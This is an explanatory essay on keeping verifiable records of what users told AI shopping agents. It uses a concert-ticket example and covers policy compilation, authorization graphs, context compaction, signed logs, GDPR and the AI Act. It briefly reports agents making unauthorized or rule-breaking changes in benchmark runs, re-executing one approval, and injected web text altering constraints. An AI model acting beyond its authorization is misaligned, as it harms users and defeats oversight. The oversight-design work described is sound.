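ACTION      11 June, 10:00:04 UTC, under policy version 1
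            cart: two upper-tier seats, $360 (search results saved)
            p1 to p5: pass; receipt saved; first use of approval
```

The source block holds the message exactly as the user typed it, in numbered pieces that the policy lines can point to. It also needs the earlier message that identifies "this show". A provider could choose badly or selectively which earlier messages count as context, so it is safer to keep the whole conversation and have the record point to the relevant parts.

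Typed text is the user's own, but the text of a spoken request comes from speech recognition software. If the user said "fifty" and the software transcribed it as "fifteen", the saved text is wrong before compilation starts. The record should therefore label transcripts and ideally keep the audio. It should also include the time of each request, to show which ones came before the purchase.

The compiler's prompt helps an auditor tell a mistake from a design decision. In Google's demonstration, for example, an instruction in the prompt kept the budget out of the mandates.

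The policy should be the exact file that the enforcement software loads, with the origin of each line. Here the labels show that the user never mentioned fees or an expiry date. The "no rule" line is probably the most useful one in the record, since it exposes the kind of error that nobody can find in the policy alone. An ordinary program can produce it by listing the pieces of the request that no rule cites. (Most requests will leave something on that list. A "please" doesn't need a rule.)

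The record keeps the playback as the user saw it because, in this case, the playback mentions the stage, which the policy omits. The approval entry shows what the user accepted and whether the user personally edited any line.

Finally, the action entry links the purchase to the policy version in force and to the search results, which would show whether the $960 pair near the stage was still on sale. It also records how many times the agent has used the approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can execute one approval several times. If the agent bought two tickets twice, each purchase would pass the "exactly 2" rule.

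### Linking each rule to its sentence

The links between the policy and the request are the hardest part of this record to produce reliably. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, give a worked-out method for written requirements. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a NIST standard that stores a policy as a graph, in which the nodes are users, resources and groups of them, and the edges record who may do what. Their system, NGAC-IR, builds the graph in three steps:

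1. A language model reads one sentence at a time, with the two sentences before it as context, and fills in a form called an intermediate representation. The form records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition, along with the sentence's identifier. A grammar restricts the model's output so that it always fits the form.
2. An ordinary program converts the forms into a graph. The same forms always give the same graph, and every node and edge lists the sentences it came from.
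3. The program exports the graph as a draft for the Policy Machine, NIST's own software for enforcing these policies. Meanwhile, a back-translation check writes each rule as an English sentence and asks a model, in a separate call, whether the source sentence states that rule. A person reviews the mismatches before anyone enforces the draft.

Five simple checks, none of which uses a model, run alongside the back-translation. One flags any sentence that contains a word such as "may" or "must" if its form records no permission or duty. When a reviewer finds an error in a sentence's form, only that form has to change, and the later steps take seconds to rerun.

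The researchers tested NGAC-IR on 714 sentences from public requirements documents for a health-records system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system. The output was faithful to the sentence in 95.7% of cases, compared with 90.2% for the team's previous system, which relied on several commercial models. Faithful output could still have a minor problem, such as a resource name that was slightly too general, and only 77.0% had no problem at all. Counting such output as faithful is lenient for permissions, because an overly general name can make the policy too broad. The researchers graded the outputs themselves, with help from a language model, but hid which system had produced each one.

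NGAC-IR made errors on 31 sentences. In 18 of them, it recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another. For example, if a sentence says that a health worker "is presented with" a list of conflicting appointments, NGAC-IR might record only that the list is part of the system, so nobody gets permission to see it. It also gave an automatic duty the wrong trigger in seven sentences, dropped a condition in four and named the wrong object in one. The remaining error came from an empty sentence.

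The review step sent 75 sentences, about a tenth of the total, to a person, and these included 26 of the 31 errors. In three of the five errors it missed, the rule had lost a condition. Such a rule still reads like its source sentence, so the error is hard for a model to detect.

The links make the review practical. In another test, the researchers planted 120 errors in correct graphs by changing rules to name a broader resource than their source sentences did. Structural checks found 11 of the errors, and back-translation found 109. Each flag linked to the sentences behind the rule, 2.5 on average, so a reviewer had little to reread.

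Sentence-level links would not have caught the missing stage, though. The user put the budget and the stage in one sentence, so the budget rule would cite that sentence and make it look covered. The rule "at most $1,000" would also pass the back-translation check, because the researchers tell the judging model to accept a rule if it is one of several that the sentence states.

The sample record therefore splits the request into clauses. If a model does the splitting, it can make mistakes of its own, but a program can at least confirm that the pieces add up to the full message. A rule might also cite a clause it has nothing to do with, so a back-translation check would still be worthwhile. (NGAC-IR couldn't have compiled this request anyway, because its form has no way to express quantities.)

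The enforcement tests show why an auditor needs the file that the software loads as well as the forms. The Policy Machine answered all 390 test requests as the graph required. But it can't check conditions, and the standard export keeps them only as comments, so 98 of the 715 permissions apply more widely than their sentences allow. A permission to register until registration closes, for example, would never end. The enforced rule can therefore be wrong even when the link and the form are both right. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for the application to check.

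### When the user changes the request

When the user asks for a third ticket for their sister, the agent will buy the wrong number of tickets if the provider keeps the old approval. But if the provider discards the whole approval, the user has to reread five lines because one has changed.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a way to change only the affected part. The graph has three kinds of node: things the user has authorized, facts from a trusted source such as the current price, and values derived from these. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Every node has a version number, and a derived node also stores the version numbers of the nodes it depends on. If one of those nodes changes, the derived node is out of date, and the software must recompute it before the agent can rely on it.

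Six operations can change the graph:

| Operation | Effect | Ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Adds something the user has authorized | A budget of $1,000 |
| Group | Approves a set of related actions, with some shared terms | Tickets and train seats for the same day |
| Revise | Replaces part of an authorization | Three tickets instead of two |
| Revoke | Withdraws an authorization | "Don't buy them after all" |
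| Observe | Records a fact from a trusted source | The price when the sale opens |
| Confirm | Approves a specific action and its consequences | This cart, with no refunds |

All of these except Observe require an authenticated response from the user, so text on a web page can't revise the budget.

The sister's ticket is a revision. The show, the seller and the expiry don't depend on the number of tickets, so approval of them stands. The total does, so the software recomputes it. Three tickets at $320 each come to $960, which is within the budget, and the agent can go ahead. At $480 each they come to $1,440, and the agent must ask the user to raise the budget. In what Wang and colleagues call *minimal repair*, the software requests only the smallest set of missing facts or approvals. If an action breaks a business rule that the user has no power to waive, the software blocks it.

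Some consequences need their own approval even when the user has approved the action. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller loses $152 by paying for a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate, and approving the booking doesn't count as approving that loss.

A developer has to write these dependencies in advance and can get them wrong. A user who offered $1,000 for two tickets might well expect to pay $1,500 for three, but the software treats $1,000 as fixed unless the developer made the budget depend on the quantity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct specifications.

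They tested it with three language models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from a customer-service benchmark with simulated users. Without a guard, agents made at least one change that broke the rules or lacked authorization in 75 of the 492 runs, compared with 8 runs with the graph and between 41 and 45 with each of three existing guard systems. Agents with the graph completed at least as many tasks as unguarded agents in five of the six combinations of model and domain. Two language models judged which changes were unsafe, and a person settled their disagreements.

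Updating only the affected part seems to reduce unsafe runs. On the airline tasks, a version that discarded all earlier approvals after every change had 21 unsafe runs across the three models, compared with 6 for the full method. With 50 tasks per model, some of that difference could be chance.

The researchers also built a benchmark that tests repeated and simultaneous changes. Reusing an old approval without checking whether anything had changed led to unsafe actions in 702 cases, while using the graph led to none. When the simulated user would answer up to four requests, the graph method reached a safe, correct outcome in 91.7% of cases, compared with 37.5% when everything was discarded after each change. The same team wrote the benchmark's fixed rules, so the results mostly confirm that the method works as designed.

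For an audit, the graph has one gap. Each node stores a value and a version number but has no field for the message behind them. The sample record can supply the message:

```
SOURCE    7 June, 09:24:40 UTC, typed in the phone app
  w6      Actually, make it three, my sister is coming.
POLICY, version 2
  p1      quantity: exactly 3    from w6, replaces w1
  p2-p5   unchanged
APPROVAL  7 June, 09:25:10 UTC, covers the change to p1
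```

Version 1 stays in the file, because an auditor must check each purchase against the version in force at the time.

The agent also has to remember the change on Friday. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks the surrounding software shortens the conversation, often by replacing older messages with a summary. This is called *compaction*. A summary written on Tuesday might mention two tickets, $1,000 and the stage but leave out the sister.

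Shah and Kathrotia point out that tracking revisions isn't enough if compaction then drops them. They cite tests on a suite called ConPACT in which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. They propose extracting the constraints from the user's own messages before the agent reads any web pages, so that injected text can't alter the list. After each compaction, a model would check that every constraint is still there, and a fixed rule would block or repair the summary if one is missing.

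They also tested how well different logs reveal such failures, using 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. A log of the agent's tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faulty runs. Their fuller records, which cover every point where information moves between the conversation, the agent's memory and the outside world, revealed 98.3%. Checking these records without a model still caught 91.7%, and missed only constraints that a summary had lost by paraphrasing. Real faults will be less clear-cut than planted ones, but the difference between the two kinds of log is large. The fuller records are also small, at about half a kilobyte each.

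### Saving the words first, and the policy too

The provider's software should save each message before the model processes it. If an auditor asks the model afterwards what the user wanted, the model may give a paraphrase, or repeat something it read on a web page. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the code around the model therefore writes every record to a store that the agent can't modify.

This protects the record from the agent but not from the provider, who runs that code. Shah and Kathrotia exclude attacks in which a provider rewrites its own store. To address this, the user's device could sign each message before sending it and keep a copy. The provider could still lose the message but couldn't replace it with a different one.

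The compiled policy should be stored along with the message, the model version and the prompt, because an auditor who compiles it again from those may get a different result. Habib and colleagues set their model to the least random setting, fixed its random seed and ran it three times on the same 234 sentences and the same server. The number of outputs that exactly matched the reference still varied by up to two, which they attribute to the way graphics processors handle many requests at once. That difference is small, but shopping agents are unlikely to run under such controlled conditions. The five airline policies from one pipeline differed enough to change which cancellations went through. The provider may also have retired the model by the time of a dispute.

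*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) requires every recorded result of a software check on an agent's action to come from a deterministic test. It forbids a verifier to prompt a model again, because "re-running a non-deterministic check is not verification". The same reasoning applies to compilation. Compiling the instruction again would show what policy the model might have written on 7 June, but the dispute is about the policy it did write.

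Engineers can still rerun the compiler to find out whether the fault is systematic. If 19 of 20 new attempts leave out the stage, it is, and other customers' policies are probably missing the same line.

NGAC-IR reduces how much stored data an auditor has to take on trust. It turns the forms into a graph without using a model, so anyone with the saved forms can repeat that step exactly and confirm that the stored graph follows from them.

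Model changes also matter when an auditor reviews more than one purchase. Mih divides an agent's history into *configuration epochs*, each with its own identifier. A new epoch begins when the company changes the model or the policy rules. If version 4.1 of the compiler tends to drop preferences, an auditor can select only the purchases from that period.

### What a signed log proves

A complete record is of little use in a dispute if the provider could have edited it. The usual protection is an append-only log, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Two individual IETF drafts apply this method to agents, one to record what the user authorized and the other to record what the agent did.

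Nelson (2026) points out in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* that the company that runs an agent usually holds the only account of what the user authorized, and an auditor may be investigating that company. Under the draft, the user signs a receipt with their own key, and the software publishes it to a log before the agent gets control. The receipt lists the permitted and forbidden operations, some prohibitions that the company can never override, and a time window. It also contains a hash of the company's instructions to the agent. If the company later changes those instructions, the hash no longer matches and the software refuses the agent's action.

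However, the instructions it fixes are the company's. The receipt has no dedicated field for what the user typed, and Nelson bans ordinary language from the list of permitted operations because a phrase like "manage email" doesn't identify a definite set of operations. A developer could put a hash of the user's message in the optional metadata, which the signature also covers, but other companies' software would ignore it.

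Nelson says the protocol doesn't eliminate the "semantic gap" between what a user authorizes and what they intend. For example, a user who authorizes an agent to write to a calendar may not intend to let it delete every event. The draft tries to narrow the gap with a trial run. The agent first attempts the task in a sandbox with no real access, the software records everything the agent tries to use, and the user signs a list based on what it needed. This should help with the calendar, because the record would show an attempted deletion, but it wouldn't help with the concert, because buying upper-tier seats uses the same website and payment service as buying seats in row 5.

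Chaining reveals whether someone has inserted, altered or removed an entry in the middle of the log, but not whether someone has cut off the most recent entries or shown different versions to different people. If the message about the sister was the last entry, a provider could drop it and every remaining link would still verify. Nelson recommends logs that independent parties monitor.

Mih's draft covers the agent's side and builds on SCITT, an IETF design for public logs of signed statements. The software writes a record called a *capsule* for every decision about an action, including refusals, so the $1,024 cart that the monitor rejected would leave one. An order counts as "confirmed" only if the capsule contains a hash of the seller's response, so a provider can't present an attempt as a completed purchase. Another field is true only if a person made the decision, which stops a company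 from describing an automatic approval as human oversight.

For the $360 seats, the capsule would show that all five checks passed, the seller confirmed the order, and no person was involved at that moment. These facts are accurate, but none of them concerns the stage. Mih leaves it to other records to show whether an action was permitted, but a capsule can cite those records by hash, so it could point to the sample record.

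According to Mih, the signature and the log entry establish what the capsule contains and when someone registered it, but not that the software recorded events faithfully. Even an honest provider will produce a valid capsule for tickets that don't exist if an attacker forges the seller's reply. A valid signature also shows only that someone held the key, so the reader must find out separately whether that person had any authority. Registration makes it harder to leave out or backdate a capsule, so a registered capsule is better evidence than one the provider merely kept.

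Even the method of hashing can affect what a record proves. Two files with the same content can differ in spacing or field order, so software converts them to a standard form before hashing. In *Canonical Payload Binding* (2026), a companion draft, Mih and Sokolov describe an earlier method, now withdrawn, that removed empty fields before hashing. If a record listed w5 with an empty set of rules, somebody could have deleted that entry without changing the hash, removing the evidence of the missing line. The replacement method keeps empty fields. The draft's stated scope excludes the real-world meaning of a record.

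Signing and logging the message on Monday prevents the provider from later denying that the user mentioned the stage, and the user from adding a demand for aisle seats after seeing the tickets. But the signatures would be just as valid if the policy ignored the sentence about the stage, so someone still has to compare the message with the policy and decide whether the model understood the request. The message itself shouldn't go into a public log, because entries can't be removed. A salted commitment, a short value that fixes the text without revealing it, is enough to prove later what the user typed, as long as someone has kept the message.

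## Privacy, retention periods and proof without disclosure

Many companies would rather not keep the user's message, and some of their reasons are good. The concert request is fairly harmless, but people also tell agents that they need an aisle seat because of a bad hip, or paste in a password so the agent can log in. A company that stores millions of such messages has to protect them from thieves and from its own staff. The messages also mention people who never agreed to have their information stored, like the user's sister.

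Requests also reveal bargaining positions, which is probably why Google's demonstration agent kept the budget out of its mandates. Even an expiry time can suggest that the buyer is in a hurry, for example if the permission runs out tonight.

In issue 180 on AP2's public GitHub repository, a contributor objects that AP2's first version gives merchants the whole Intent Mandate, including its plain-language description, before anyone has committed to a purchase. The contributor points out that a shopper can ask a clerk for help without showing a bank statement, and proposes keeping the mandate between the user and the agent's provider. The agent would send sellers ordinary product searches, then itself check each cart against the mandate.

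The contributor also thinks this would simplify disputes. A complaint that the agent ignored its instructions would involve only the user and the provider, and a seller couldn't argue for its own reading of the mandate.

The privacy argument is convincing, but withholding the playback from a seller would weaken the user's case against that seller. It would also leave the agent as the only party checking carts against the user's description, which its provider's model may have written badly. AP2 v0.2 makes much the same tradeoff.

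A signature can reveal information even when the text is hidden. In *Optional Privacy-Preserving Authorization for IntentMandate using Anonymous VDCs*, another proposal on the repository, mpratapa warns that if an agent shows the same signature to several merchants, they can work out that they are dealing with the same person.

### What agent products keep

Products that record agents' actions often omit the instructions people gave the agents. Docker, whose software runs agents in isolated environments, describes in its documentation audit records that contain only metadata. These records include the user, the time, the target of the action, the decision and the name of the policy rule that matched, but no prompts, agent output or parameter values.

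If the ticket agent ran on Docker, the log could show that it connected to the seller's site and which rule allowed this. An auditor could check that the rule worked, but could learn nothing about the seats. (The rules in question cover things like network and file access, and an organization normally writes them in advance, so they are a different kind of policy from the five lines.)

Even these tidy records need careful reading. One of Docker's sample records has the decision "deny", and the documentation describes it as a blocked request. But the record's enforcement mode is "audit", in which Docker records decisions without enforcing them. An auditor who looked only at the decision could wrongly conclude that the software had blocked the request.

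GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a beta feature that records the sessions of coding agents on GitLab's software development platform. Storage is off by default, and GitLab writes no session data to its database until an administrator turns it on. Even then, for some kinds of session GitLab stores only metadata, such as the timing, the model and the names of the tools, without prompts or responses. A missing record might therefore mean that nobody ran an agent or that nobody turned storage on.

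Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records who used the assistant, when and in which application, and which files it drew on, but not the text of the conversation. Microsoft stores that text in the user's mailbox, where an organization's investigators can search for it. This separation is sensible because the people who monitor activity don't need to read everyone's messages. But the two stores have separate retention rules, so a log entry can outlast the conversation it refers to.

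### What data protection law allows

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives providers a reason to delete personal data. Article 5 allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists indiscriminate collection and storage among the risks to data minimisation. Under Article 17, people can often make a company erase their data.

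None of this forbids a provider from keeping the concert request. Proving what a customer authorized is a legitimate purpose, and the policy can't prove it alone, so there is a good argument that the provider needs the customer's words. Deciding how much of the conversation to keep is harder, because an auditor would like all of it, while data minimisation favours keeping less. One workable compromise is to keep everything from the first mention of the purchase to the last message about it, store it separately from data used for training or advertising, and limit access to a few people.

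Article 17 has an exception for data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Once the ticket buyer complains, the provider can rely on it to keep the request. The exception is harder to use before any complaint, because if a possible future lawsuit were enough, the provider could keep everything forever.

A retention period is easier to defend if it follows the deadlines for complaints. Under PSD2, a customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, and English law generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract. Thirteen months seems reasonable for an agent that spends money, but keeping shopping conversations for six years would be hard to justify, at least for small purchases.

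The GDPR can also help the user get the evidence. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which would normally include their own messages, and the company usually has a month to respond. Article 18 lets a user who needs the data for a legal claim require the company to keep it, even if the company no longer needs it. The ticket buyer should make that request early, because neither right can restore text the provider has already deleted.

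### Whether the AI Act requires the instruction

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some records only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant article, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after it goes on sale, and monitoring its use.

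These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

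An agent that buys concert tickets probably isn't high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't apply to it. A recruitment agent better illustrates what the article does and doesn't require. Suppose a recruiter tells the agent to shortlist applicants without penalizing career breaks, but the compiled policy requires five years of continuous employment. The log might record hundreds of rejections and the rule behind each, but not the instruction about career breaks.

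A regulator could argue that this log is inadequate because nobody can identify the risk without seeing what the recruiter asked for. Article 12's wording allows that argument, but its treatment of input data weakens it. The Act defines "input data" as data on the basis of which a system produces an output, which is broad enough to include an instruction. Yet Article 12 expressly requires logging input data only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and even then only the inputs that led to a match. This suggests that lawmakers did not intend to require every high-risk system to log its instructions.

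The retention rules don't ensure that the original instruction will be available in a dispute. Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the system, as far as they control the logs. Six months is less than half the time an EU customer has to report an unauthorized payment. More importantly, the duty covers only what the log contains, so it preserves the instruction only if somebody chose to log it.

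Technical standards may settle more of this in practice. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a preview of a draft international standard on AI logging, lists a user's request and its outcome among the events that trigger a log entry. However, a system could record that a request arrived at 09:14 without saving its text. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, lists the information that the draft says a log should contain. This is mainly details of errors and how the system handled them, with times, component names and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The list does not include the text of the request. The overview also describes long-term storage as appropriate only for logs that regulation or legal purposes require.

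The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which makes it harder to collect only what is necessary. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither this standard nor its European companion was final.

### When a court stops the deletion

A lawsuit can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

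OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds and lost, although its duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The order exempted some customers, including businesses with agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing. If a shopping agent had run under such an agreement, OpenAI would have had no conversation to preserve.

This case offers the ticket buyer little comfort, because millions of people's conversations were kept for somebody else's lawsuit and OpenAI restricted access to the stored copies. But it rests on a principle that could help the buyer. US courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and if it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the court may presume that they were unfavourable to the company. A written complaint that mentions the stage and asks the provider to save the chat could trigger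 that duty. A routine deletion before anyone complained usually wouldn't lead to a penalty.

### Why a plain hash gives the text away

The provider could log a hash of the request and keep the request itself private. The IETF draft that stopped carrying the user's instruction now allows this. Although a hash can't be reversed, someone could recover a short request by hashing likely sentences until one matches.

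Consider a card network that sees the hash of a ticket request. It might try 1,000 events, 10 quantities, 1,000 budgets and 100 ways of phrasing the request:

1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 100 = 1 billion candidates

One good graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so the whole search takes a tenth of a second. The network could narrow the list further because it would also know the seller and the amount paid. Real messages vary more than this, and one unexpected typo makes the search fail, but a language model could supply many more phrasings. Somebody who already suspects what the user wrote can check that guess with a single hash.

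The answer is a commitment, which mixes in a random value that an outsider can't guess. It could work like this for the concert request:

1. The user's phone picks a random 128-bit value, *r*, and computes *C* = hash(*r* followed by the message).
2. It sends *r* and the message to the provider over an encrypted connection. The provider repeats the calculation, and both sides sign *C* along with the time.
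3. *C* goes into the log. The user and the provider each keep *r* and the message.
4. In a dispute, either of them sends *r* and the message to the adjudicator, who recomputes *C* and compares it with the log.

*r* has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all for a single candidate sentence, at ten billion a second, would take about 10²¹ years. Finding a second input with the same hash is also infeasible, so neither the user nor the provider can later produce a different message that matches it.

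The provider has to check the calculation in step 2. Otherwise a dishonest user could commit to a request for aisle seats but send one that never mentions them. The random value *r* also has to stay secret. Storing it next to the hash, as websites usually do with hashed passwords, would bring the search back to a tenth of a second.

Opening the commitment for the adjudicator reveals the request to the adjudicator but not to the seller, the card network or anyone else who reads the log. The adjudicator could then prove to others what the request said, so a confidentiality order or a confidentiality term in the arbitration rules is still necessary.

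AP2 faces the same guessing problem with shopping carts. Payment companies receive a hash of the cart, and some carts have few possible contents. A cart of concert tickets, for example, is limited to the seats in the hall. The seller's software includes the seller's signature in the text it hashes, and AP2 relies on randomness in that signature to prevent guessing. Without the randomness, a snooper could assemble the same cart, get the seller to sign it and compare the two hashes. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open shopping standard that AP2 works with, points out that AP2's documents are inconsistent about the remedy. One passage requires a type of signature that includes randomness, while another accepts any type as long as the cart contains enough unpredictable data. UCP gives every checkout its own identifier, which would meet the looser rule.

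### Showing part of the text

A dispute about the stage doesn't require the user to reveal the budget. AP2's mandates already let an agent show some values and withhold others, a technique called *selective disclosure*. The software joins each value to its own random salt and hashes the pair. The signature covers only the hashes. To reveal one value, the holder sends that value and its salt. The recipient hashes the pair and checks that the result is among the signed hashes.

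In AP2, the screen where the user approves the mandate can also add decoy hashes that correspond to nothing, so that a seller on the approved list can't count its competitors.

A provider could treat the request in the same way, with a separate salt for each clause. The user could then prove to the seller that the request included "we want to sit as close to the stage as possible" without revealing the $1,000. But a clause on its own can mislead. Suppose the user had added "but anything is fine if it's under $400". Revealing only the clause about the stage would then give a false account of the request, even though the text was genuine and signed.

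The seller should therefore be able to see how many clauses the user has withheld, which means leaving out the decoys. An adjudicator should normally get the whole request in private. (A more advanced method, a *zero-knowledge proof*, could show that the hidden text contains the word "stage" without revealing anything else. It wouldn't show whether the user wanted to sit near it.)

### Who should hold the text

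Neither the provider nor the user should have the only copy of the message. The provider is the obvious custodian because it receives every message, but it may want this one to disappear if its model left something out. The user may want the same if the message contains the line about $400. A seller or card network has less to gain from losing the text but has no need to read it, and giving either of them the text would bring back the problem that issue 180 describes.

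Assuming that both sides signed the commitment on Monday, the result depends on who still has the message and *r*:

| Who still has them | What an adjudicator can establish |
|---|---|
| The user and the provider | The exact request, from either copy |
| Only the user | The exact request, and the provider can't credibly deny receiving it |
| Only the provider | The exact request, if the provider produces it |
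| Nobody | That the user sent some message by 09:14 on 7 June |

If only the provider has a copy of the user's original words, the user may have to rely on a court order or a right of access to get them. That is as bad as having no record of the words. AP2's mandates have a similar weakness, because a hash of a withheld value is useless in a dispute if nobody has kept the value and its salt. AP2 tells implementers to store both with the mandates, but doesn't specify for how long. Under UCP, people may need to check mandates months after a purchase.

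This weakness helps with the right to erasure, which seems to conflict with an append-only log because nobody can remove an entry. If everyone who holds the message and *r* deletes them, the entry is in practice a random number, and even a correct guess at the message can't be confirmed. Partly for this reason, France's data protection authority recommended commitments over plain hashes in its 2018 guidance on blockchains. Deletion also destroys the proof, so the user should know about any open dispute before asking for it.

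For an ordinary purchase, two copies are probably enough, one in the provider's restricted store and one in a backup that the user controls. A phone alone is a poor backup because people lose phones. For larger sums, an independent custodian could also hold an encrypted copy that it can't read. The user would have a key that opens this copy without the provider's help, and the provider would have to hand over a second key when an adjudicator orders it.

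Most consumers won't keep careful backups, so the provider's terms should state how long it keeps the user's original instruction and what happens if it loses it early. One fair term would be that if the provider deletes the instruction before the promised date, the adjudicator accepts the user's account of it, provided that account is plausible.
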